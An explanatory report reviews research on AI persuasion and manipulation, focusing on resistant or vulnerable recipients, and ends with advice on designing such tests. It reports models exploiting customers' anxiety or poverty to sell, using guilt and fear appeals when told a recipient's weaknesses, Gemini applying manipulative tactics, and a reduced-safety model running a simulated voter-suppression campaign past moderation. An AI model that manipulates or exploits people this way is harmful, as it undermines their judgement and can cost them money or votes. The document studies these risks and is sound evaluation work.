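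Of the 15 models, 12 exploited anxiety or lack of money. Newer models weren't consistently better or worse. The newest Gemini model in the test had some of the largest targeting effects, at 19.4 points for anxiety and 21.6 for lack of money. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the business's preferred option, and GPT-5.4-mini exploited customers who lacked money less often than customers who didn't. In one case, it advised a customer with little money not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell. So developers can apparently prevent this kind of targeting, although the test doesn't show how OpenAI did it.

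When the instructions also told the openly available models to hide the sales goal and sound neutral, the models promoted the business's option in 26% of replies instead of 54%. The effect of targeting customers with little money stayed at about 10 percentage points, but the effect for anxious customers disappeared.

The customers were scripts that didn't react, so Jiang and colleagues measured only what the models wrote. Their results therefore depend less on the quality of a simulation than most in this section. But they don't cover anything after the first reply, including what a model does when a customer objects.

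Their research also shows that exploitation is hard to recognise without knowing whom the chatbot was talking to. A recommendation to pay in instalments "given your situation" means something different to a customer who has said they are broke than to one who has said they are rich. When the researchers reversed what customers had disclosed, 4,226 replies changed from exploitative to acceptable or vice versa. A program given only these replies could do no better than chance at classifying them, while one also given the customer's message was right 96% of the time.

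### Telling the persuader about a weakness

Another way to test for exploitation is to describe the recipient's weaknesses to the persuader and see what changes. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models as persuaders. GPT-4o played the recipients, each with one of five personalities: emotionally sensitive, conflict-averse, gullible, anxious or resilient. The persuader received a description of the personality in only some of the trials. Another model then rated how much the persuader had used each of 15 unethical tactics, from 0 for absent to 2 for clearly present.

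Persuaders used more of these tactics when they knew the recipient's weaknesses, even when the task was harmless. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for guilt-tripping in harmless tasks rose from 0.70 to 1.28. The tactics also varied with the recipient's personality. In harmful tasks, GPT-4o scored 1.80 for manipulative emotional appeals with sensitive recipients and 1.12 with resilient ones.

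The increase may be partly a response to a hint, just as a salesperson told about a customer's insecurities may reasonably assume they are supposed to use them. A better comparison would give the persuader an equally long description of something irrelevant, such as the recipient's taste in music. Jiang and colleagues largely avoided the problem because the customers in their study mentioned their difficulties in passing, and every message had a matched opposite. The four models also date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

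The same research includes persuaders that look similar until the resistant recipients are considered separately. Another model rated the persuaders' effectiveness in harmful tasks from 1 to 5.

| Persuader | Average for the four vulnerable personalities | Resilient personality |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.91 | 3.27 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 2.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.47 | 1.93 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.74 | 2.33 |

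Claude and GPT-4o were equally effective with vulnerable recipients, but Claude did half a point better with resilient ones. The comparison is imperfect, partly because Claude refused most of the harmful tasks and so may have attempted a different mix of tasks. Every persuader did worst with the resilient personality, which is unsurprising because its instructions were to resist.

Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw something similar in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, where language models tried to talk one another out of true facts. Two persuaders had similar overall success, but one did best against models that gave in easily and the other against models that held firm. The listeners weren't playing people, so this is evidence that persuaders can have different strengths, but not evidence about human resistance.

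### Recipients with hidden resistance

In most of these experiments, the persuader either knows about the relevant trait or can read it in the first message. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the persuader has to infer it. Each simulated recipient had one of four kinds of resistance. Some held a firm belief and wanted evidence, some saw their position as part of who they were, some resented pressure, and some had mixed feelings. In one of the 120 test scenarios, a hospital manager has to persuade a senior doctor to give up a treatment protocol he helped develop.

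The researchers trained a small model to persuade these recipients, rewarding it for signs that they were becoming more receptive as well as for the final decision. It won full agreement in 52.5% of the scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model without this training. The trained model asked a question in about 80% of its opening messages, then moved on to detailed plans and requests for a commitment.

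This shows that training can make a small model much better at handling several kinds of simulated resistance. It is weaker evidence that the model discovered the strategy for itself, because every persuader's instructions advised asking about concerns before arguing, and part of the reward depended on doing so. The researchers acknowledge that success in the test partly reflects how well a model follows this advice.

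The 52.5% figure also combines the four kinds of resistance. Only 22 of the 120 recipients were the kind that resents pressure. The trained model could have failed with all 22 and still reached 52.5% by persuading 64% of the others.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers wrote the resistance into the recipients' instructions themselves, borrowing from the theories of reactance and inoculation. Commands and repetition were supposed to make recipients more resistant, and a strategy repeated more than twice without progress was supposed to stop working on them for good. The researchers describe such rules as "our design choices". A persuader that avoids commands should do better with a recipient instructed to resist them. That result would show that the recipient followed its instructions, but it would not be evidence that reactance theory is true of people.

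Real people don't always behave as reactance theory predicts. The gentle "motivational interview" would probably have done well in a simulator built on that theory, but it did poorly with real opponents in the experiments by Argyle and colleagues.

A simulated recipient's resistance also depends on which language model plays it. Liu, Shen and colleagues tested their trained persuader on 60 scenarios with three models as the recipient. It won full agreement in 45% of conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, 52% with Qwen3-14B and 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna. The scenarios and hidden profiles were the same each time, so the 30-percentage-point range comes from the models playing the recipients.

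### Recipients with full personalities

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated recipients a fuller character, including personality traits and a way of speaking. Ten language models, which couldn't see these profiles, tried to change the recipients' opinions in debates, improve their outlook in counselling sessions, or get them to agree to everyday requests such as a lift to the airport. The strongest models wrote good arguments but were only moderately persuasive, scoring below 6 out of 9 on average.

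When the researchers let the persuaders read the full profile before a debate, persuasion scores rose by an average of 18%, and all ten models improved. Most experiments on people have found much smaller gains. In the UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, tailoring increased the effect by about 5%. The scales differ, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable.

Simulations are likely to exaggerate the benefit of tailoring. A simulated recipient has little personality beyond its profile, so a persuader that has read the profile knows nearly everything that makes this recipient different from others. A real person's profile leaves out most of what matters, such as a recent family argument about the same topic. Errors in profiles may also matter less in simulations. Han and colleagues found that inaccurate profiles had little effect, whereas real readers in the charity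 experiments rated posts written for the wrong kind of person as less persuasive.

Han and colleagues checked their simulated recipients against real people, which many simulation studies don't do. They took real online debates, removed the original poster's last message and had the simulated recipient write a replacement. They then tested whether the replacements sounded more persuaded in debates that had changed the poster's mind. When a debate that had changed the poster's mind was paired at random with one that hadn't, the first got the higher score 67% of the time for recipients with a personality and 60.5% for recipients without one. Guessing would give 50%.

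In a second check, five people had 50 conversations with a persuader, and simulations of the same people had matching conversations. The average persuasion scores were close, at 4.94 for the people and 4.77 for the simulations. But the correlation between each person's score and their simulation's was only about 0.45, so a researcher who used the simulations to identify resistant people would often pick the wrong ones.

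### Recipients that agree too easily

A simple way to test a simulated recipient is to give it a very poor persuader. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5, which made real arguments, with a persuader that only repeated, every turn, that a claim was true or false.

Two of the three simulated recipients were ordinary language models, one of which also received a description of how a person's beliefs on the topic relate to each other. The third had a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs with explicit probabilities. For example, someone who comes to believe that short videos damage attention becomes more likely to agree that social media makes people stupid. After each message, the system identified which beliefs the arguments affected, adjusted the probabilities, and had a language model write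 a reply that fitted the new beliefs.

| Simulated recipient | How much further the trivial persuader moved it than GPT-5 did | Trivial persuader's rank out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | +7.6 points | 2nd |
| Language model with a description of linked beliefs | +9.8 points | 1st |
| Belief network | −6.9 points | 6th |

The ranking in the last column comes from a second experiment, in which the trivial persuader competed with five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. It beat most or all of them with the ordinary simulated recipients but came last with the belief network. Someone who used the ordinary recipients to compare persuaders might therefore conclude that repeating a sentence works better than leading models do.

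Some individual results were absurd. One ordinary recipient moved by 89 points on whether governments should be able to censor the internet when the trivial persuader restated its position, but by less than a point when GPT-5 argued for the same position.

No people talked to the trivial persuader, so the belief network performed better only if people would mostly ignore that persuader. That seems very likely, but the network's other advantages are less certain. Its conversations scored 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and about 64 for those of the ordinary recipients. But another language model gave these scores, and they may not reflect how people change their beliefs.

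Moore and colleagues also compared each simulator's final beliefs with those of real people who had started with similar beliefs. The average errors were almost the same for all three simulators (between 0.143 and 0.145), and slightly smaller than when they used one real person to predict another (0.151). A simulator can have this smaller error without being realistic. For example, if people move by 0, 20 or 40 points equally often, a simulator that always moves by 20 points never produces anyone who resists, but its average error is only about 13 points. Using one randomly chosen person to predict another gives an average error of about 18.

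Resistant people were common in the human part of the research, where participants rated their agreement after every message from GPT-5. The researchers sorted 84 participants into two groups based on these ratings. The 44 people in one group barely changed their ratings, while the 40 in the other changed theirs a lot early on and then drifted partway back. The sorting method produces groups whether or not there are distinct types of people, so people may instead fall along a continuum. Either way, a simulator whose ratings nearly always change a little would misrepresent both the people who barely change and those who change a lot.

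### Simulating particular people

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on three topics before and after they read three Reddit comments on each. Six language models then simulated each person, using the person's first answer, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality scores, as well as the same comments.

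The real people often kept exactly the same opinion, but when they changed it, they tended to move further than the models predicted. The simulated people changed their minds more often, but usually by one step on the five-point scale. The models were therefore worst at reproducing the people who matter most for a study of resistance.

Accurate averages hid these errors. GPT-5-Mini's simulated people ended up with an average opinion only 0.01 points from that of the real people, but the model's typical prediction for an individual was wrong by 0.82 points, the second-largest error of the six models. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest individual error, at 0.64 points.

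The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing, and the correlation between their rankings and people's was close to zero for all six. Real people disagreed a lot about which comments were best, but a model tended to rank the same comments highly whichever person it was simulating. This is a serious problem for studies of tailoring, which depend on different arguments appealing to different people.

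Demographics and personality scores didn't consistently make the simulations more accurate, perhaps because they barely predicted how the real people's opinions changed. Including the person's real starting opinion did help. When the models had to estimate it, they produced too few people with strong views, and their predictions of the final opinions were clearly wrong as well. A researcher who simulates a population from census data alone will therefore probably start with too few committed opponents.

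Pohl and colleagues warn that such errors could accumulate over several rounds, because each round starts from the opinions the last one produced. People in their study only read comments and didn't argue with anyone, so simulations of live conversations could be more or less accurate.

### Where the accuracy of the recipient matters

How much this undermines an experiment depends on what the experiment is meant to test. Jiang and colleagues needed simulated customers only to say that they were anxious or short of money, as real customers sometimes do. Their finding that many models exploit such statements would hold even if no simulation could predict how a real customer would reply.

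The findings of the therapy experiment by Williams and colleagues apply to real chatbots if some real users reward harmful conduct and can be identified from what they say in conversation. The researchers argue that this is plausible for at least a small minority, which is enough for targeting to occur. The simulation shows clearly how targeting can arise, but it doesn't show how many users are like this or how fast a real chatbot would learn to find them.

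Simulated recipients need to be accurate if they are used to rank persuaders or predict how sceptics will respond, and the evidence so far suggests that they aren't accurate enough. A persuader trained against them may also learn to exploit faults that people don't have, such as a weakness for repetition. Liu, Shen and colleagues showed that their persuader's skills carried over to two other recipient models, which is somewhat reassuring. But language models may share the same faults, and the researchers haven't tried their persuader on people. It therefore matters that Akbulut and colleagues at Google tested manipulation on people, some of whose decisions had real stakes.

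None of these studies compared simulated sceptics with real people who scored high on reactance or distrust of AI. Researchers could do this fairly cheaply by adding a reactance questionnaire and a question about trust in AI to an ordinary persuasion experiment. They would give a simulator each person's answers and starting opinion, then check whether it could predict whose opinions would barely change. The simulator would have to do better than a simple rule that predicts the same change for everyone with the same starting opinion.

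## What published tests report about groups

Companies and governments judge the risk of AI persuasion partly from a few published tests. Akbulut and colleagues describe the test Google DeepMind uses to check whether its Gemini models can manipulate people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ranked seven models from four companies by how many people they won over. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined earlier comparisons of AI with human persuaders. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, Anthropic tests its Claude models by having them run influence operations on a simulated social media platform.

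| Test | Recipients | Outcome | Groups reported | Conduct measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 people in the US, UK and India | Change in belief, willingness to act on it | Country, initial opponents | Eight manipulative tactics, for policy only |
| Chen, Kalla and Le | 19,145 people from Prolific | Share who ended up on the AI's side | Supporters and opponents of each policy, in the second experiment | Ten persuasion strategies |
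| Meta-analysis | 17,422 people in seven studies | Difference between AI and human persuaders | None | No |
| Anthropic | Simulated platform, no people | Success in running a campaign | None | Yes, since conduct is the outcome |

None of the four published tests gives results for people who distrust AI, dislike pressure or are alert to persuasion tactics. Two give results for people who initially opposed the position being argued, as the UK AI Security Institute's trials did.

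### Google DeepMind's test

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on three topics. In the policy experiments, people considered a proposal for their own country, such as a national minimum wage in India. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, one of which worked better but had a higher risk of side effects.

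Each person rated their view from 0 to 100. About a third then talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a model that had the same hidden goal but was told only not to deceive anyone. The rest read one-sided arguments on cards. Afterwards, people rated their view again and had a chance to act on it. In the policy experiments, for example, they could sign a petition or give part of their bonus to a campaign group, which the researchers had secretly made up.

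The researchers used a different definition of persuasion for initial opponents than for other people. An opponent counted as persuaded if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Anyone else counted if they moved at least halfway from their first rating to the end of the scale. The published counts give these percentages:

| Subject and starting view | AI told to manipulate | AI given only a goal | Cards |
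|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, opponents | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy, everyone else | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Finance, opponents | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance, everyone else | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Health, opponents | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health, everyone else | 59% | 50% | 58% |

On policy and finance, both versions of the AI won over more opponents than the cards did. On health, only the version with manipulative instructions did, and the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already leaned towards. The weaker health results may be due more to the cards than to the AI, because the health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive. People also found the AI repetitive on health, possibly because of its safety training.

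The AI's advantage over the cards on policy was about twice as large among opponents as among everyone else (18 points versus 9, with manipulative instructions). But this doesn't show that opponents were easier to persuade, because an opponent who started at 49 had to move only two points to count as persuaded, while a mild supporter who started at 60 had to move 20.

Like other counts of people who change sides, this measure misses opponents who move most of the way to the midpoint. It also doesn't separate opponents whose views don't change from those who become more opposed in response to the AI. Akbulut and colleagues have the ratings, so they could report how far opponents moved on average in each condition.

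The AI had less effect on what people did. On policy, 40% signed a petition for the side the manipulative AI had argued for, compared with 34% after the cards, and the difference in donations could have been due to chance. On finance, 62% staked extra money on their investment plan, compared with 52% after the cards. On health, neither version of the AI detectably changed what people did. These figures combine opponents with everyone else. A person who has just crossed the midpoint may be much less willing to sign a petition than someone who always supported the policy, so the AI could have converted many opponents without getting them to act.

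### How often the model manipulated people

Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check the replies in the policy experiments for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, and making people doubt either their own perception or the information around them. At least one of these appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was given manipulative instructions, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal.

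The two versions still changed policy opinions by about the same amount. A company that measured only opinions would have missed a more than threefold difference in conduct. The exact rates are uncertain, because the checking model was right on about 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set of mostly difficult ones.

Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to end in persuasion. Such appeals may put people off, but the model may also have used them when someone was already resisting. The researchers could investigate this by comparing how often opponents and supporters received such appeals in the existing conversations. That comparison would also help to detect a chatbot like persuader D, which mistreated only sceptics.

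The researchers varied resistance deliberately, but only in simulated people. Language models played four characters, who knew either a lot or a little about the subject and tended either to accept the AI's suggestions or to challenge them. Gemini used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies to these characters when told to manipulate and 22.3% when given only a goal. Both rates were more than twice those with real people. The published rates combine the four characters, so we can't tell whether Gemini manipulated the resistant ones more.

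### Countries and other differences between people

Akbulut and colleagues report results for only two characteristics of the participants, starting view and country. People in India differed significantly from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, for example, people in India were more likely to act on their views but less likely to strengthen them.

These comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, so they show that Indian participants behaved differently, but not that the AI affected them differently. Suppose 50% of Indian participants would sign a petition after reading the cards and 56% after talking to the AI, while the UK figures are 30% and 36%. The two countries differ by 20 points, but the AI's effect is six points in both. An interaction test would measure whether the AI's effect differs between countries.

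The researchers also asked about attitudes to AI, skill in using it, financial knowledge, willingness to take financial risks and interest in health, but the paper reports no results by these traits. They asked only after the conversation. This timing probably matters little for financial knowledge but more for attitudes to AI, which the chatbot could have changed.

Even a question asked beforehand might not distinguish between kinds of sceptic. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) discusses people who resisted a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories. Some thought it was naive. One told it that it interpreted "everything as sunshine and rainbows", and another that it believed whatever it was told. They seem to have thought of it as an honest but gullible person. Official sources might reassure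 someone worried about deception, but they would do little to persuade these people. Wardle and colleagues argue that overall results can hide such differences in how people understand AI.

### Whether the ranking of models holds among opponents

Chen, Kalla and Le had also worked on the experiment with advertised chatbot conversations. They ran two new experiments with people from Prolific, in August and November 2025.

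In the first, with 12,988 people, chatbots argued for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants or against a federal minimum wage of $15, regardless of the person's existing view on the issue. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive model on both issues. On tuition, the four models raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. These averages include both people who already agreed and people who didn't.

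In the second experiment, with 6,157 people, every chatbot argued against the person's starting view, so the ranking of models covers only initial opponents. It is similar to the first ranking, with Claude at the top and Grok at the bottom, but it combines four groups of opponents. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who held the view it argued for, compared with people who watched an unrelated video.

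| Person's starting view | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against cheaper tuition | 31.4 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 19.1 |
| For cheaper tuition | 7.1 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Against a $15 wage | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.2 | 13.3 |
| For a $15 wage | 16.2 | 14.0 | 13.4 | 10.2 |
| All four groups | 18.7 | 15.6 | 14.7 | 11.8 |

Grok came last in every group, but which model came first depended on the measure. Claude led in three groups by this measure. On the five-point agreement scale, Claude and GPT-5 each led in two, and Claude fell to third among people who opposed the higher wage. The two models' overall effects on that scale were almost equal, at 0.58 and 0.56 points.

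Many of these changes in order could be due to chance, but the result for tuition probably isn't. Claude moved opponents of cheaper tuition 0.31 points further than GPT-5 did, and moved supporters 0.15 points less. The difference between the gaps is 0.47 points, with a standard error of at most about 0.13. So which model is more persuasive seems to depend on whom it is persuading or which side it is arguing. We can't separate these two explanations, because opponents heard only arguments for the policy and supporters heard only arguments against it.

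The models' instructions affected the ranking even more. With a plain request to persuade, GPT-5 gained 20.4 points and Claude 17.4. With instructions to rely on information, Claude gained 20.3 and GPT-5 11.0, the least of the four. Chen, Kalla and Le used these instructions because Hackenburg and colleagues had found them the most effective on average. A ranking based on a single set of instructions may reflect how well those instructions suit each model.

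This research can't show whether the ranking of the models would hold among people who distrust AI. Before the conversations, participants gave their party, ideology and opinions on several issues, but the published question lists don't cover trust in AI or reactance. The researchers could still compare the models within groups such as Republicans and Democrats.

They also had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. The ratings did not cover whether the chatbot's claims were true. People changed their minds less in conversations where the chatbot rebutted more, but this may only be because resistant people raised more objections.

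### Why the meta-analysis couldn't explain the differences

The meta-analysis found 12 usable comparisons of AI and human persuaders. On average, the two were almost equally persuasive, with a standardised difference of 0.02. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small. But the results varied widely, and about 76% of the variation seemed to reflect real differences between the comparisons rather than chance.

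The researchers tested three explanations: which model wrote the messages, whether people had a conversation or read a single message, and whether the subject was politics, health or something else. None made a detectable difference by itself, which isn't surprising with so few comparisons of each kind. Together they seemed to explain 82% of the variation. However, the researchers estimated six numbers from 12 results, and a model that flexible can fit chance patterns almost as easily as real ones. It also implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4 under the same conditions, which is hard to believe. The researchers warn that the model may be overfitted.

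None of the three explanations concerned the recipients, and a meta-analysis of published averages is a poor way to study differences between them. Suppose AI moves trusting people by 10 points and sceptics by 4. If sceptics are 20% of the people in one study and 30% in another, the two averages will be 8.8 and 8.2. That 0.6-point difference would easily be lost among the ordinary differences between studies, even though the two groups differ by 6 points. All the studies recruited from online panels, so their shares of sceptics may well have been similar. To compare sceptics with other people, the researchers would need each participant's answers.

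The overall result is also out of date. The search ended in May 2025, before the experiments in which AI outperformed champion debaters.

### Developers' thresholds

Some AI companies set thresholds at which a model's abilities would call for extra precautions. In September 2025, Google added one for "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory. Version 3.1 of the framework, released in April 2026, still includes harmful manipulation among its misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

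This definition specifies a kind of situation but not a kind of person, how large a change must be to count as substantial, or how many people it must affect. It is therefore unclear whether a model with an enormous effect on a few people and none on the rest would reach the threshold.

To see what its models could do if misused, Anthropic tests versions with less of the training that makes them refuse harmful requests. In one scenario, the model runs a fake grassroots campaign to discourage people from voting, and has to get past moderation and other obstacles. Anthropic's threshold has several tiers, and the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that such a version scored in the range associated with the second. The company notes that the test relies on simulation and seems to have become too easy. A high score shows that the model can run a campaign, but the test doesn't measure which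 real people the campaign would persuade.

In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model gave fewer failed or borderline responses than Opus 4.8 in test conversations about election integrity. This is evidence about the model's conduct, but not about its effect on different voters.

OpenAI once had a threshold that came closer to covering resistant people. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the highest level for persuasion was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. A high average wouldn't be enough to reach that level, because the model would also have to persuade sceptics. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks, and said it would handle persuasion through its rules for users and investigations of misuse. It still uses the framework for other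 risks, such as cybersecurity, for which it rates GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level.

### What EU law covers

The EU's AI Act bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the AI distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

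If the harm was significant, the second ban could cover some of the conduct in the simulated customer service test, where models used customers' lack of money to sell them things. It doesn't cover a chatbot that exploits someone's distrust of AI or dislike of pressure, because neither is among the vulnerabilities it lists. A sceptic who is 80 or very poor is protected only because of their age or poverty.

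The first ban protects everyone, including sceptics, but does little for people who resist successfully. Suppose a chatbot tells a sceptic ten lies to sell them an investment and tells a trusting person one. If only the trusting person buys, only they lose money. Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU rules define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcome. They distinguish harmful outcomes from "process harm", the wrong of trying to bypass someone's judgement, whether or not it works. In this example, the sceptic suffers more process harm than the trusting person. A regulator might still act because the chatbot is likely to harm other people, but would have little reason to check whether it lied more to sceptics.

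The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. It lists harmful manipulation among the main risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. This risk covers strategic attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, including through personalised targeting. The code also mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, such as ethnicity or religion, but it doesn't ask developers to report separate results for people who resist persuasion.

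The code's reference to decision-makers may be its most relevant part for resistance. A finance minister has probably heard most of the arguments about taxes, has advisers to check new ones, and is used to lobbyists. In the comparison of AI with expert humans, the AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue. An average from an online panel could therefore be a poor guide to how a model would affect a minister. A developer assessing this risk would need results for people who are knowledgeable and on their guard.

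## How to design a test that reports on resistant people

A test that reports on resistant people can use the same ratings, conversations and control group as the standard test. The main changes come earlier, when researchers decide which groups to compare and recruit enough people for each.

### Choosing the groups

The four kinds of resistance described at the start make a reasonable set of groups.

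| Trait | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting opinion | Two ratings of the topic, some days apart | An AI that always argues against people leaves no supporters to compare |
| Trait reactance | The full Hong scale | The advice subscale is too unreliable to use alone |
| Trust in AI | Questions about AI in general and about the assistant the person uses | The answers can differ |
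| Persuasion knowledge | A task in which people spot the tactics in sample messages | The task may put people on their guard |

Researchers can include both supporters and opponents by choosing at random which side the AI argues. Some people in each group then hear each side, so better arguments on one side can't explain a difference between the groups.

Dividing people by several traits at once produces tiny groups. Four traits with two groups each make 16 combinations. If a fifth of people are resistant on each trait, and the traits are unrelated, only 16 people in 10,000 are resistant on all four. A more practical approach is to report each trait separately, then put all four in one equation. This would show, for example, whether distrustful people resist only because many of them also dislike pressure.

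Researchers should also choose the cut-off between groups before they see the results. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, did this for a system that helps people write a story about how a policy risk would affect their own lives. They predicted that it would work better on people who knew little about the issue, whom they defined as those who rated their familiarity at 2 or less out of 7. In an experiment on science funding, it raised support among these people by 0.32 standard deviations more than an expert's story did, and made almost no difference among the rest. The researchers had also planned a second analysis with the cut-off at 3, which is an easy way to check that a result doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice.

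A single cutoff may not suit every outcome. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), summaries that emphasised benefits detectably changed attitudes only among people who scored above 3.43 for trust in AI, and intentions only among those above 4.37. People below those scores may still have changed, but too little to detect. Researchers should therefore analyse the full range of trust scores as well as comparing people above and below a cutoff.

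The cutoff for counting someone as resistant should be a fixed score rather than the least trusting fifth of the sample. People who join online panels are probably more comfortable with technology than the public, so the least trusting fifth of a panel may be only mildly sceptical.

### Asking without warning people

Participants have to answer these questions before the conversation, but a page of questions about manipulative tactics just before the chat could put everyone on guard, which would hide the difference between alert people and the rest. Orchinik and Rand's one-paragraph warning roughly halved opinion change. Also telling people which side the AI would argue added no detectable protection, so a general hint seems to be enough.

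The simplest solution is to ask the questions in a separate survey a week or two earlier, mixed with questions about shopping and the news. The researchers can explain the purpose afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues ended their experiments with an explanatory video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that people had understood.

Some people won't return for the second part, and distrustful people may be the least likely to. The sceptics who do return may therefore be milder than sceptics in general, so the researchers should report how many people in each group came back. This dropout doesn't bias the comparison between conditions, because it happens before the researchers assign anyone to a condition.

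They can also ask a random quarter of participants the questions only after the conversation, to check whether the questions interfered. If the average effect is about the same in that quarter, the questions probably interfered little. Political scientists have run similar checks on other traits and usually found that the timing of the questions makes little difference, although it has sometimes mattered for questions about racial attitudes.

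### Crossing resistance with adaptation

Next, researchers assign people to conditions at random within each group, a method called stratified randomisation. This guarantees that each condition gets its share of sceptics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* used a version of this method, in which researchers sort similar people into small blocks and divide each block between the conditions. Of the 3,196 people who qualified, the researchers left out only 36, because they didn't fill a complete block.

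To find out whether adaptation affects resistant people differently, a test needs three conditions:

- a conversation with the model about something unrelated
- a persuasive conversation in which the model has no information about the recipient
- a persuasive conversation in which the same model has the same instructions, plus information about the recipient

Suppose that 20% of people are resistant and the test gives these results:

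| | Other people (80%) | Resistant people (20%) | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without information | 10 | 2 | 8.4 |
| With information | 9 | 8 | 8.8 |

The information quadrupled the AI's effect on resistant people, from 2 points to 8, and slightly reduced its effect on everyone else, from 10 points to 9. The average rose by only 0.4 points, from 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 to 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 8 = 8.8, so anyone who looked only at the averages would conclude that the information hardly mattered. Tailoring produced about the same average gain in the UK experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and their published results can't rule out a pattern like this one.

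The information given to the model should include the traits that define the groups. A model that has only someone's age and party would have to infer reactance from what they write before it could treat reactant people differently. Researchers could compare a profile of demographics and opinions with one that also includes reactance and trust scores, though each extra condition requires more people.

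A fourth condition, in which the model gets another participant's profile, would show whether any gain comes from information about the participant or just from longer instructions.

The model without a profile can still adapt to what people type, so comparing the two persuasive conversations measures the value of the profile, not of adaptation in general. Adding a fixed written message would show how much the live conversation contributes.

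Finally, the test should record what people do as well as what they think. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 people, varied how warm an assistant was and how much it drew on the person's context. The cues that changed persuasion did not detectably change how much people relied on the assistant. The paper recommends that persuasion experiments measure decisions and include untailored assistants.

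### How many people the test needs

Differences between groups take many more people to detect than average effects do. Suppose that an AI's average effect is 7 points, and that ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points after allowing for people's starting opinions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need

people = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² ÷ 7² = 144

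with half of them in the control group.

Now suppose they want to know whether the effect differs between two groups of equal size. They have to compare four averages instead of two, and each average comes from a quarter of the people. This doubles the standard error, as the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Bringing it back down takes four times as many people, so they need 576 to detect a 7-point difference between the groups.

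But a difference as large as the average effect would be unusual. Gelman suggests assuming a difference half that size, such as effects of 8.75 and 5.25 points. Halving the difference quadruples the required sample again, to 2,304 people, 16 times the original number.

Unequal groups make matters worse. According to the formula in *Utilising high-dimensional data in randomised clinical trials* (2023), if a share r of the sample is resistant,

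people = number needed for an average effect of the same size ÷ (r × (1 − r))

Detecting an average effect of 3.5 points takes 576 people. If 10% of the sample is resistant, detecting a 3.5-point difference between the effect on resistant people and the effect on everyone else takes 576 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9), or 6,400 people.

| What the researchers want to detect | Resistant share of the sample | People needed |
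|---|---|---|
| Average effect of 7 points | Any | 144 |
| Difference of 7 points between groups | 50% | 576 |
| Difference of 3.5 points | 50% | 2,304 |
| Difference of 3.5 points | 20% | 3,600 |
| Difference of 3.5 points | 10% | 6,400 |

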